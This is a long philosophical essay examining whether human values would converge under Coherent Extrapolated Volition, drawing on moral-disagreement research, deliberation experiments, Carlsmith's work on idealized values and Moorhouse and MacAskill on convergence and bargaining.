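According to Premise 4, people now disagree because of ignorance, errors of reasoning and muddle. If so, people who reasoned well and agreed on all the relevant facts would disagree about almost nothing else. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in the best circumstances that human inquirers could hope for. He thinks the extent of radical disagreement is essentially an empirical question, though philosophers have made fairly little use of the empirical research. One exception is Richard Brandt, who went to Arizona in the 1940s to study Hopi ethics.

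### The Hopi and their birds

Brandt reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told him that nobody objected when the birds died. Most white Americans would have called this cruel.

Brandt looked for a difference in belief that could explain the difference in attitude. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals were unable to feel pain, or that they would be rewarded for their suffering in an afterlife. He concluded that the two groups had the same beliefs about animal suffering but fundamentally different attitudes to it.

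The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubting that anyone could show that people in such a case agree on all the facts. Two people may agree that a bird feels pain but disagree about what a bird is, how it is related to people, or what the children are doing when they play with it. Brandt would have had to understand all these beliefs before he could call the remaining difference purely moral.

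Her objection makes radical disagreement hard to prove, but it doesn't help premise 4 much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* points out in a similar case that anyone who explains a disagreement by differences over facts must also be able to separate the facts from the values. If nobody can do that, we don't know whether the Hopi and white Americans would agree after learning the same facts.

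There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the bird example. Brandt had fairly few informants, and many white Americans of the time shot birds for sport. A person can also know that a bird is in pain without vividly imagining that pain. If extrapolation includes vivid imagination as well as knowledge, a Hopi father might come to object to the game, and an American hunter might stop shooting birds.

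### Honour in the American South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) used newer evidence to argue that some moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions. Their main case comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found that white men in the American South were more likely than white men in the North to think an insult justified violence. Nisbett and Cohen traced this to a "culture of honour" that herders brought from places such as Scotland, where a man known for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

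Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes a field experiment in which employers received a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

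Doris and Plakias see no sign that Northerners or Southerners are irrational or have their facts wrong. The two groups seem to agree about what counts as an insult, and Southerners don't obviously profit from being quick to fight. Doris and Plakias also report an experiment in which Chinese and American students read about officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to say this was wrong and the Chinese students tended to say it was right, though both groups gave similar answers about how much suffering each choice would cause.

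Critics have questioned how deep these differences go. Southerners may be more willing to forgive violence without thinking it more permissible. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for what happened to the innocent man. Fitzpatrick takes this to suggest that they also cared about his liberty but gave more weight to the peace of the town. This interpretation reduces the disagreement about which things are good, but not the disagreement about what the officials should do, which is what an AI would have to advise them on.

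Nisbett and Cohen's explanation may also make the case less troubling for premise 4. If honour is mainly a way to protect cattle, a Southerner who has reliable police and no cattle might give it up once he understood this. But *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the theory that honour norms are a deterrent. A man who values honour for its own sake may also still value it after learning why his ancestors did.

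An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Doris helped to write accepts that vivid knowledge of the harm done by honour killings and brawls might change the mind of a man who endorses honour violence. But he might still answer "death before dishonor", and the entry puts the burden of argument on those who predict that he would change. In a discussion of abortion with Roko, Yudkowsky put the burden on those who predict that disagreement would last. Neither side has observed anyone under the conditions of knowledge and reflection they are arguing about.

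Fitzpatrick adds that most people have never tried to reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, by adjusting their particular moral judgements and general principles until they fit together. They judge quickly and from feeling, and often can't say why. For example, many people condemn sex between consenting adult siblings but can't name a principle that explains their view. Fitzpatrick argues that surveys of such people tell us little about what they would think after reflection. This is a fair defence of premise 4 against Doris and Plakias, but it leaves the premise untested. It also assumes that careful reflection would lead different people to the same judgements.

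### Two arguments in opposite orders

Reflection is path dependent if its result depends on the order in which facts, arguments and experiences arrive. Suppose that Anna and Ben have exactly the same dispositions and no view yet on whether it is right to harm one person to save several. They will both hear two arguments:

- A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Diverting it seems right, so what matters is how many people live.
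- A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. This seems wrong, so nobody may use a person merely as a means.

Suppose each argument moves an undecided person four points towards its conclusion, but anyone who already has a view gives only half weight to an argument against it. Anna hears about the trolley first and moves to +4. The surgeon case then moves her back two points, so she ends at +2, believing that we should save the greater number. Ben hears about the surgeon first, moves to −4, and ends at −2, believing that people have rights we can't override to save a greater number. If each of them goes through both arguments again in the same order as before, Anna ends at +4 and Ben at −4, so more discussion widens their disagreement.

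If Anna and Ben had given full weight to every argument, both would have ended at zero. If the order of the arguments only biased them, extrapolation should correct the bias, as it should for jurors, who reach the same verdict whichever witness speaks first if they weigh the evidence properly. But the first argument may also have changed what Anna and Ben care about. Anna now sees the surgeon's critics as people who want to avoid personal guilt, and Ben sees adding up lives as a failure of respect. Each judges the second argument by a standard learned from the first, and the AI would already need to know which standard is correct to say which of them has made a mistake.

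Real people do show such order effects, including people with a lot of practice. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles of this kind to 324 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to pause and consider other versions of the case before answering. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issue made the effect smaller. Each study measured the effect within a single questionnaire, so they can't show that it lasts.

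The effect could be larger over a lifetime if people's minds become less flexible as they age. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) compares reflection to sledding on fresh snow, where the first tracks make it harder to take another route later. The essay suggests that people "imprint" on a morality when young and rarely change it after about 25, though this is an informal impression with exceptions such as Peter Singer, who changed his version of utilitarianism late in his career. An AI could reset the mind and rerun the extrapolation in many different orders, then look for conclusions that most of the runs reach. But the essay warns that how many do would depend on which starting minds and experiences the programmers included. Nobody has a neutral list of permitted experiences. It would presumably include moral philosophy and exclude brain damage, but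 it is unclear whether it should include a moving sermon or psychedelic mushrooms.

Path dependence is a source of what Yudkowsky calls spread. If half the possible orders of hearing the two arguments lead Anna to believe in saving the greater number, and the other half lead her to believe in rights, her volition about the surgeon is unpredictable, and the AI should give it little weight. But no order of these arguments would lead her to let all six people die when she could save them without sacrificing anything. Path dependence removes agreement only on questions where different orders lead to different answers.

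### Which kind of reflection counts

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. He finds the theory attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what to want. But there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may give different results.

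Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who knows everything and therefore needs a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, where complex patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and their purpose involves ideas that no human brain could contain. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. If Carlsmith went through the process that produced this being, he would agree with it. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so his later agreement doesn't show that the process was a good one.

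Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who hasn't read it will think it corrupts people, but after reading it will think it improved their understanding. This makes it hard to decide whether extrapolation should include reading the novel.

Even if an ideal version of the person had all the facts, including what the novel says, facts alone would not settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. Carlsmith sees no reason why knowing everything would settle it if knowing a little about the world can't. He also doubts that any neutral rule determines how much weight to give simple principles and how much to give common sense when they conflict. In science, one can favour whatever balance has led to true theories, but on the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about values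 to check the balance against.

The AI might instead ask people how they want to reflect. Yudkowsky takes this approach when he has the AI extrapolate people as they wish they were. Carlsmith points out that people may be as divided about this as about anything else. Someone who hates a colleague and wishes that she didn't has two desires, and we need an argument for why the wish should override the hatred. Some people would also choose a bad procedure, such as one that permanently fixed their present beliefs before they learned much. Appealing to what they would want if they were better informed doesn't solve this problem, because we still have to say how to idealise them. The approval of the people a procedure produces doesn't justify it either, since brainwashing can also produce people who approve of it.

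Carlsmith allows that different procedures might lead to similar values. Even if they don't, he thinks people can tolerate a lot of vagueness, because hardly any plausible version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. His idealised selves could therefore agree to rule out some goals without agreeing on which ones to pursue.

He also suggests that some of what looks like discovering one's values is really choosing them. If a person has not yet decided what to stand for, there may be no answer for an AI to compute, and the person remains free to reject whatever an idealised self would want. This is a serious problem for premise 5, because two people with similar minds could know everything relevant, make no mistakes, and still choose differently. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is that the AI should leave the options open and wait, which respects the choice but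 does not produce agreement about what to choose.

### Competition for status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in *Morality is Scary* (2021) that for most people morality is largely a competition for status, an idea he took from the journalist Will Storr's book *The Status Game*. He thinks many people who work on AI imagine humans as rather like moral philosophers, who suspect that they are confused and want to reason their way to better values, when only a small minority are like this.

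On this account, a group begins to admire some trait, perhaps by accident. People compete to display it, and each display raises the standard for the next. Dai's example is filial piety in China, which became more extreme over the centuries until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a healing broth for a sick parent. He says such a change feels like moral progress to those who take part. He also applies the account to his own friends, who gain status by showing that others have reasoned carelessly.

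If Dai is right, growing up further together could increase disagreement, because different groups would admire different traits and then exaggerate them. The condition that people be *more the people they wished they were* wouldn't correct this, since a devoted son who has cut his own arm may well wish he were even more devoted. Dai adds that people rarely discuss the competition for status openly, because nobody gains status by admitting that they hold a moral view to gain it. He thinks people would agree about the right way to reflect only after a philosophical breakthrough so convincing that everyone accepted it.

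In an exchange about this argument, another writer suggested that people go to such extremes when one part of them overrides the rest, and that less fear would make this rarer. Dai answered that people caught up in an extreme morality often feel no inner conflict. The other writer thought that the conflict was still there but harder to see. Crowds cheering a dictator may look united only because they have no choice, and the son may similarly have suppressed the part of himself that wanted to keep his arm whole. If extrapolation let people weigh all their motives without fear, they might give up the most extreme ideals, though neither writer offered a way to test this.

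Status can also spread better values. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that concern for honour helped to end duelling in Britain and the binding of girls' feet in China. People had long known the arguments against both, but gave up the practices only when they began to look shameful or ridiculous. This supports Dai's claim that status drives moral change, but it is evidence against the idea that the direction of change is always arbitrary, since people may need status to make them act on an argument that is already good.

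### When people talk it over

Experiments on deliberation come closest to a direct test of premises 4 and 5, and several have reduced disagreement among participants. In September 2019 the organisers of America in One Room invited a representative sample of 523 American voters to spend four days near Dallas. The participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts, and met in small moderated groups to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys without deliberating.

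James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that, after a deliberation event, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 79% to about 40%. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 62% to 21%.

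This is good evidence that many people's political opinions depend on not having heard the other side. But the questions were mostly about policies, which are means rather than ends. A Democrat who learns what the bonds would cost can stop supporting them without caring any less about poor children. The voters also had four days, shared a country and a language, and had agreed to take part in a civil discussion. CEV would have to predict the results of far longer reflection, including by people who would have refused to take part.

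AI can help with such discussions. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised them after members criticised them. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups increased by about eight percentage points on average. This is a modest effect, equivalent to four people in every 100 changing sides and turning a 50–50 split into 54–46. People can also endorse the same statement because its wording leaves out what divides them.

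Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) asked about values more directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and chose three divisive questions, including how an AI should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the AI should pay attention to when giving advice. Participants then read stories about a person who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that participants considered wiser.

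In this study, 89% of the participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves looked for advice about abortion, often ranked at the top. The study's method resembles CEV more than an opinion poll does, because participants judge which changes they would regard as improvements. But a language model wrote the stories, which may have made some changes sound wise. Participants also didn't have to agree about abortion itself, since two people can both want the girl to get patient and honest advice and still vote for opposite laws.

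An argument can increase disagreement while moving everyone in the same direction. In 2020, Schwitzgebel and colleagues reported an experiment in which some university students had a class on the ethics of eating meat and others had one on charitable giving. Later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The chance that two randomly chosen students would disagree about the statement was therefore 49% in the meat group (2 × 0.43 × 0.57) and 41% in the charity group (2 × 0.29 × 0.71). If the arguments eventually persuaded nearly everyone, disagreement would fall again, but an AI that stopped the extrapolation halfway would find less agreement than at the start.

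Changing people's minds is also different from correcting them. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people talked about political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Two people who come to agree after such a conversation may do so out of ignorance.

### What philosophers and graduates disagree about

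Moral philosophers have spent years on arguments that the voters near Dallas heard for a weekend at most. The philosopher Brian Leiter thinks moral philosophers provide the best evidence of radical disagreement because they come closest to ideal conditions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers which theory of ethics they accepted or leaned towards. Even after more than two thousand years of argument, no theory had a majority. About 37% chose virtue ethics, 32% deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one.

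The same philosophers agreed much more about some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary cases and 13% thought it wasn't. About 75% rejected capital punishment and 18% accepted it. So people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree on what to do, which is all that CEV needs. But this agreement may have little to do with reflection. The philosophers surveyed work mostly at universities in English-speaking countries and Europe, where liberal views are common, and many may have held these opinions before they studied philosophy.

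Philosophers are also a doubtful model of extrapolated people. They earn a reputation by defending new positions, which gives them a reason to keep disagreeing. Each has only a few decades to work, and then their students start again. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement, because people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. Tersman identifies a more basic difficulty. Philosophers can't say exactly what good moral reflection consists of, so when two of them disagree, each can claim that the other hasn't reflected properly, and there is no agreed way to check.

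More education doesn't reliably reduce disagreement among the general public either. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) analysed American survey data on six scientific subjects. Beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with people's politics and religion, and beliefs about climate change varied with their politics. On all four subjects, the gap between political or religious groups was wider among people with more education and more scientific knowledge. Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign of such a gap on genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which had not become matters of political or religious identity.

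These results don't show that education causes the gap. Educated people may know better what their party or church believes. And most of the questions have factual answers, which extrapolated people would know. The study is more of a warning about Yudkowsky's second condition, that people *thought faster*. Someone who gets better at reasoning but doesn't want to find out whether they are wrong may only get better at defending what they already believe.

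### Agreement from growing up together

If people came to agree after a long shared history, that would not prove their natures had been the same all along, because people also come to agree by influencing one another. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group included people from only one city. Members of most groups became more alike in their views, while the two cities moved further apart. Human nature was presumably the same in both cities, so the difference came from whom people talked with.

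A 2019 experiment by Michael Macy and colleagues shows that chance can determine which party takes which side of an issue. They divided more than 4,000 Americans into several separate groups, or "worlds", and asked them about unfamiliar issues on which neither party had yet taken a position. In some worlds, participants could see how earlier Democrats and Republicans had answered. Democrats and Republicans in those worlds took opposite sides, but which party took which side varied from world to world, depending on the first few people to answer. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might have attributed the division to a deep difference in values.

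An AI could use the same method on CEV. Suppose it models humankind growing up together 100 times, with small changes in who meets whom, and checks each time whether people think parents may choose their children's genes. In every run, 95% of people end up agreeing on an answer. If that answer is yes in 98 runs, something all the runs share must be producing it, such as human nature, the facts, or a custom that was already widespread at the start. If it is yes in only 50, human nature doesn't determine the answer, and people have reached agreement by influencing one another. A single run couldn't distinguish these cases, because 95% of people would agree in both.

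Even the first result wouldn't prove that people's natures agree, because the largest or most confident culture might win nearly every time. Fitzpatrick notes that if globalisation reduced moral diversity because one culture came to dominate the others, this would not be the kind of convergence philosophers have in mind when they ask whether reflection leads to agreement. Contact between cultures also doesn't always make them more alike, since national values have on the whole moved apart since 1981 despite more trade and travel.

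The AI could check for domination by also extrapolating cultures separately. If Hopi and Southerners who never met reached the same view of revenge, that would be strong evidence that the view came from something they share. If they reached it only after generations of living beside a much larger population, their agreement would be weaker evidence. But separate extrapolation isn't a neutral standard, because it would leave out contact between cultures that might have made people kinder. Readiness to learn from others is also part of human nature, and it explains how people can come to share a value, though not which one.

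CEV can act on an agreement whatever its cause, but it lets people exclude influences they wouldn't want. A Hopi grandmother might want her volition to reflect what her own people would come to think, without pressure from more than 300 million other Americans. Someone in Colorado Springs might likewise want to exclude Boulder's influence. The more people exclude one another's influence, the less agreement growing up together can produce.

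## How alike values must be for volitions to cohere

Limited agreement may still be enough for CEV, because how alike people's values need to be depends on what the AI will do. It might only prevent certain outcomes, it might also set a few general rules, or it might decide the future in detail.

### Preventing, setting rules and planning in detail

Agreeing on which futures to prevent requires the least similarity in values. Suppose people compare 100 possible futures and each person finds 20 of them terrible. If the same ten are on everyone's list, the AI can rule out those ten with unanimous support, even if people have different favourites and object to the ten for different reasons. But the AI needs more agreement as it rules out more futures, since excluding 99 amounts to choosing the hundredth. People who agree on what to prevent may also disagree about how to prevent it. An AI that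 stops anyone from building a paperclip maximiser may have to watch every laboratory, and some people would mind that much more than others.

General rules require agreement on something positive, though people can then use the rules for their own purposes. Yudkowsky was thinking less of laws than of how nature appears to behave. One current rule is that people grow old, weaken, get sick and die, and he would prefer the opposite. Someone who thinks a life needs an ending could accept a rule that lets people choose whether to age, but not one that makes everybody immortal. Volitions are therefore more likely to cohere on permissive rules. These rules still won't satisfy someone who objects to what others will do with their freedom, as opponents of abortion do.

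To plan the future in detail, the AI would need answers to questions such as how many people should exist, how much land should stay wild and what kinds of minds to create. Each answer uses up resources that a different answer would need. Whether similar values guarantee similar answers depends on the form the values take.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose Clara and David have to divide one unit of resources between safety, which gets a share x, and comfort, which gets a share y. Clara gives safety a weight of 0.51 and comfort a weight of 0.49. David's weights are the other way round.

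Suppose first that extra safety or comfort matters less the more of it there already is, so that Clara's value is 0.51 log x + 0.49 log y, where x and y are the shares of resources spent on safety and comfort. A little more safety is worth 0.51/x to her per unit, and a little more comfort is worth 0.49/y. Her best split makes these equal, at x = 0.51 and y = 0.49. David's best split is x = 0.49 and y = 0.51. If David decides, Clara loses 0.02 × log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.0008. She would be equally badly off if she lost about 0.08% of the resources and divided the rest herself.

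Now assume that every unit of safety is worth as much as the last, so that Clara's value is 0.51x + 0.49y. She will spend everything on safety, and David will spend everything on comfort. Yet Clara gets 0.49 from David's choice instead of the 0.51 she would get from her own, a loss of about 4%. With an even split, each would lose only 2%.

The final case adds a share z for liberty. Clara's value is x × y × z, while David's is x × y, because he doesn't care about liberty. If David decides, he puts half into safety, half into comfort and nothing into liberty, so Clara's value is zero, however safe and comfortable everyone is. If Clara decides, she puts a third into each good, and David's value is 1/9 instead of 1/4.

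| Clara's value | Clara's choice | David's choice | Loss if the other person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 log x + 0.49 log y | 51% safety, 49% comfort | 49% safety, 51% comfort | equivalent to 0.08% of the resources, for both |
| 0.51x + 0.49y | all safety | all comfort | about 4%, for both |
| x × y × z (David's is x × y) | a third each | half safety, half comfort | everything for Clara, about 56% for David |

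Clara would answer a questionnaire about the importance of safety and comfort the same way in the first two cases. So we can't learn from surveys like Schwartz and Bardi's whether people with similar priorities would make similar choices for the whole future. A poll of favourite futures, on the other hand, could exaggerate disagreement. In the second case, it would show total disagreement between two people who would hardly mind each other's choice.

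The third case is the dangerous one, and some philosophers take it seriously as a description of how value works. The essay collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) discusses value as the product of several factors. But Clara ends up with nothing only because David decides alone. If they set aside a tenth of the resources for liberty and divide the rest equally between safety and comfort, David keeps 81% of his best result and Clara gets 55% of hers.

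### From good manners to redesigning the universe

People agree much more about small decisions than about very large ones, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014). He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. Their ideologies barely predict whether they are rude or compassionate to the people they meet, but are better at predicting how they vote. We would want an explanation if the Marxist gave money to a conservative party. If each had complete power to redesign the universe, ideology would be the best predictor of what they would do. Armstrong thinks each one's paradise would almost always be hell for the others, and quite possibly for its designer.

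Armstrong concludes that the further the AI extrapolates, the less agreement it will find, because the condition that people be *more the people they wished they were* draws on these grand ideals. He would therefore find humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards.

A drawback of this order is that people's present agreement includes their shared mistakes. An AI that identified what people agreed on in a century when most accepted slavery might have started from a common volition that included it. It is also unclear what it would mean for a common volition to learn new facts, since only individual people learn things.

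Armstrong's readers disagreed about why people agree on everyday matters. One thought that reality constrains people's behaviour but not their fantasies. Another thought the constraint was mainly social. A third replied that social pressure makes people behave alike much faster than it makes them value the same things. If the third reader is right, some everyday agreement is only in how people behave, and it might disappear if they no longer had to get along.

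One reply evidently came from Yudkowsky, since its writer discusses CEV as his own plan. He says the AI should model what a Christian would choose if he shared the AI's predictions of what would follow from each choice, rather than tell him "God doesn't exist" and model him shouting that the AI is wrong. Grand theories would then matter mostly where they affected concrete situations that people would have to live in. Asked whether this had always been the plan, he says he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly before and is still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

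This answer works well when an ideal is attractive only from a distance. A Marxist who experienced an ordinary day in his utopia might want changes. The answer works less well for choices that nobody would experience as a whole, such as how many people should live in other galaxies. A utilitarian and a libertarian could correctly foresee every life in two possible futures and still disagree about which future was better.

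### Whether other people are paperclip maximisers too

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose all its worth if it lacked just one of the things people care about. Carlsmith discusses three of his examples. Without boredom, people might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Without a desire for contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a successful civilisation might contain nobody who felt anything.

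The reasoning resembles Carlsmith's point about the two schools of utilitarians, who agree about familiar cases but not about extreme ones. A powerful AI searches far beyond familiar cases, so the future that scores highest by a slightly wrong standard may be no better than a random one when judged by the right standard.

Carlsmith asks why this reasoning should apply to slightly wrong values in an AI but not to slightly different values in another human. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Even people who care only about pleasure might settle on slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the galaxies the other used as wasted.

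Yudkowsky explains the danger from AI partly by saying that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals. Carlsmith answers that the same is true of humans. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AIs to have a tangle of drives, with their final goals depending on how the conflicts among those drives happen to get resolved. Carlsmith thinks this describes people quite well too, and notes that Soares has given human examples himself.

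Taken to its extreme, the reasoning would leave each person trusting only their present self, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he questions several of the assumptions behind it, including that somebody will take control of the whole future and optimise it without limit.

Carlsmith says that people who share Yudkowsky's outlook often respond impatiently that AI is about to kill everyone, so humans arguing about whose values it should have are fighting over a poisoned banana. This may be a good reason to postpone the question, but it doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky gives a better answer on Arbital. If Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to differ, Alice can persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to prefer hers only if they think it is closer to their own. He suggests that all five might as well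 settle on extrapolating everyone. Like the example of the electron, this argument supports CEV only as a procedure.

The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, doubts that small errors are so destructive. She argues that AI systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose, even though one could call faces fragile because they look wrong without it. Yudkowsky's three cases are like the missing nose, or the missing share for liberty in the example of Clara and David, but many differences between people may be more like the one between 0.51 and 0.49. If so, humans have less to fear from one another's values, but a slightly misaligned AI might also be less dangerous than Yudkowsky thinks. To share his pessimism about AI and remain optimistic about people, one has to show that humans rarely lack a component that others consider essential.

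The comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* also objects to Carlsmith's essay, denying that people have exact "True Values" waiting to be found. Any account of a person's values depends on choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. Two people's values may therefore differ by less than the vagueness in each person's values.

Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Each person would be a disastrous ruler for the rest, but all of them could support an AI that fed everyone. The reader concluded that people's values may not need to be in control, as long as the AI includes them. This is a strong reply in the case of CEV, which gives nobody sole control, but it works only if there is enough food and nobody wants others to go hungry.

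The reader also suggested that people's theories diverge more than their instincts. People give very different answers when asked whether it is right to endanger one life to save ten. If they had to make such decisions regularly as leaders, they might act much more alike and adjust their theories afterwards. The reader gave no evidence from actual leaders.

Carlsmith points out that people with different values have never had to trust one another with the whole future. Laws, competing institutions and limits on anyone's power have let them live together without finding out what each would do as dictator. Most people may therefore have much less in common than their peaceful coexistence suggests.

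### An unkind majority

Agreement can also be dangerous. The volitions of Yudkowsky's unkind 80% would be highly coherent with one another, but the 80% might allow people to create and torture innocent beings. He adds that they might vote to exclude the kind 20% from the process, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too.

Counting strong wishes for more gives the kind minority some protection. If the AI simply added up weights, the 20% would balance the 80% once each of them cared four times as much. That seems achievable, since most of the 80% would gain little from other people's freedom to torture. But a balance may not be enough, because if the AI does nothing when neither side wins, it won't stop the torturers. The 20% need enough support for a ban, and the victims can't add to it because they don't exist yet and have no volitions to extrapolate.

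Yudkowsky refused to solve this by writing rights into the original procedure. One reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with a design that left basic rights to a majority. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, so if most extrapolated people didn't, the majority might win. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would adopt its own bill of rights in whatever replaced the original procedure.

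Rovner would have preferred each person's volition to govern only that person. Yudkowsky objected that this choice would be irreversible, because independent individuals would have no way to rewrite the arrangement between them, whereas a collective procedure could still decide to give everyone independence. He also asked what would happen to infants, since a six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that points towards becoming a human adult, and extrapolating it alone might produce something very strange. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a separate CEV for each community and met the similar objection that nobody could undo the division if it turned out to be a terrible idea.

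Yudkowsky allowed one safeguard, an off switch. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try another starting point, but he thought they should have about three attempts at most. Choosing among three options would give them log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

The judge's job would be hard because a good future might also be shocking. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. A judge who rejected every horrifying future would block moral progress, while a very tolerant judge might approve the future that the unkind 80% wanted.

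### How likely convergence is

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set a higher standard than coherence. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good, and would want to act on it. These people would have to want to do whatever is best, even if that differs from what they care about now. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would happen even under reasonably good conditions.

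People with very different outlooks already agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence, because such goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure will try to cure diseases, and so will someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants. But with enough technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second might consider that a poor life.

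Present agreement is also partly a result of pressure. In 1890, after heavy federal pressure to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and the change in their beliefs seems real. But their beliefs changed in the direction the more powerful side wanted, and different pressure might have led to a different belief.

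Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk that everyone starts from the same place. After 10 metres, people are still close together whichever way they went. Two people whose directions differ by one degree will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same destination. A shared psychology might do so, but only if it continued to once people could redesign their own minds, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some to do.

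They don't think past moral progress settles the matter either. The movements against slavery and for civil rights depended heavily on people who could protest on their own behalf. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. Future people may also design digital minds that never complain about serving them, so progress in how we treat animals or digital minds would need some other cause.

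Better advice from AI would remove many factual mistakes, and each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections. But if the result of reflection is path dependent, people with different starting points could still arrive at different views.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis brought him to between 5% and 10%. These figures are personal judgements that depend on his and Moorhouse's view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that view, one remaining disagreement can remove nearly all of a future's possible value, as David's indifference to liberty did for Clara.

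CEV can succeed with much less than full agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two moral views, each with a list of improvements that begins with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty. The lists share many improvements before they reach a point where the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other. An AI that followed CEV could make every improvement before that point and then leave the choice between the two futures open.

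### What bargaining could add

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to converge and then trade with the rest. Suppose there are 100 units of resources near Earth and 900 far away. Elena mainly wants a good life for herself and the people she knows, so a nearby unit is worth 1 to her and a distant one 0.01. Tom wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, so every unit is worth 1 to him. Elena owns 90% of each kind and Tom owns 10%. Her share is worth 98.1 to her, and his is worth 100 to him. If Tom swaps his ten nearby units for her 810 distant ones, her total rises to 100 and his rises to 900, out of the 1,000 he would have if he owned everything.

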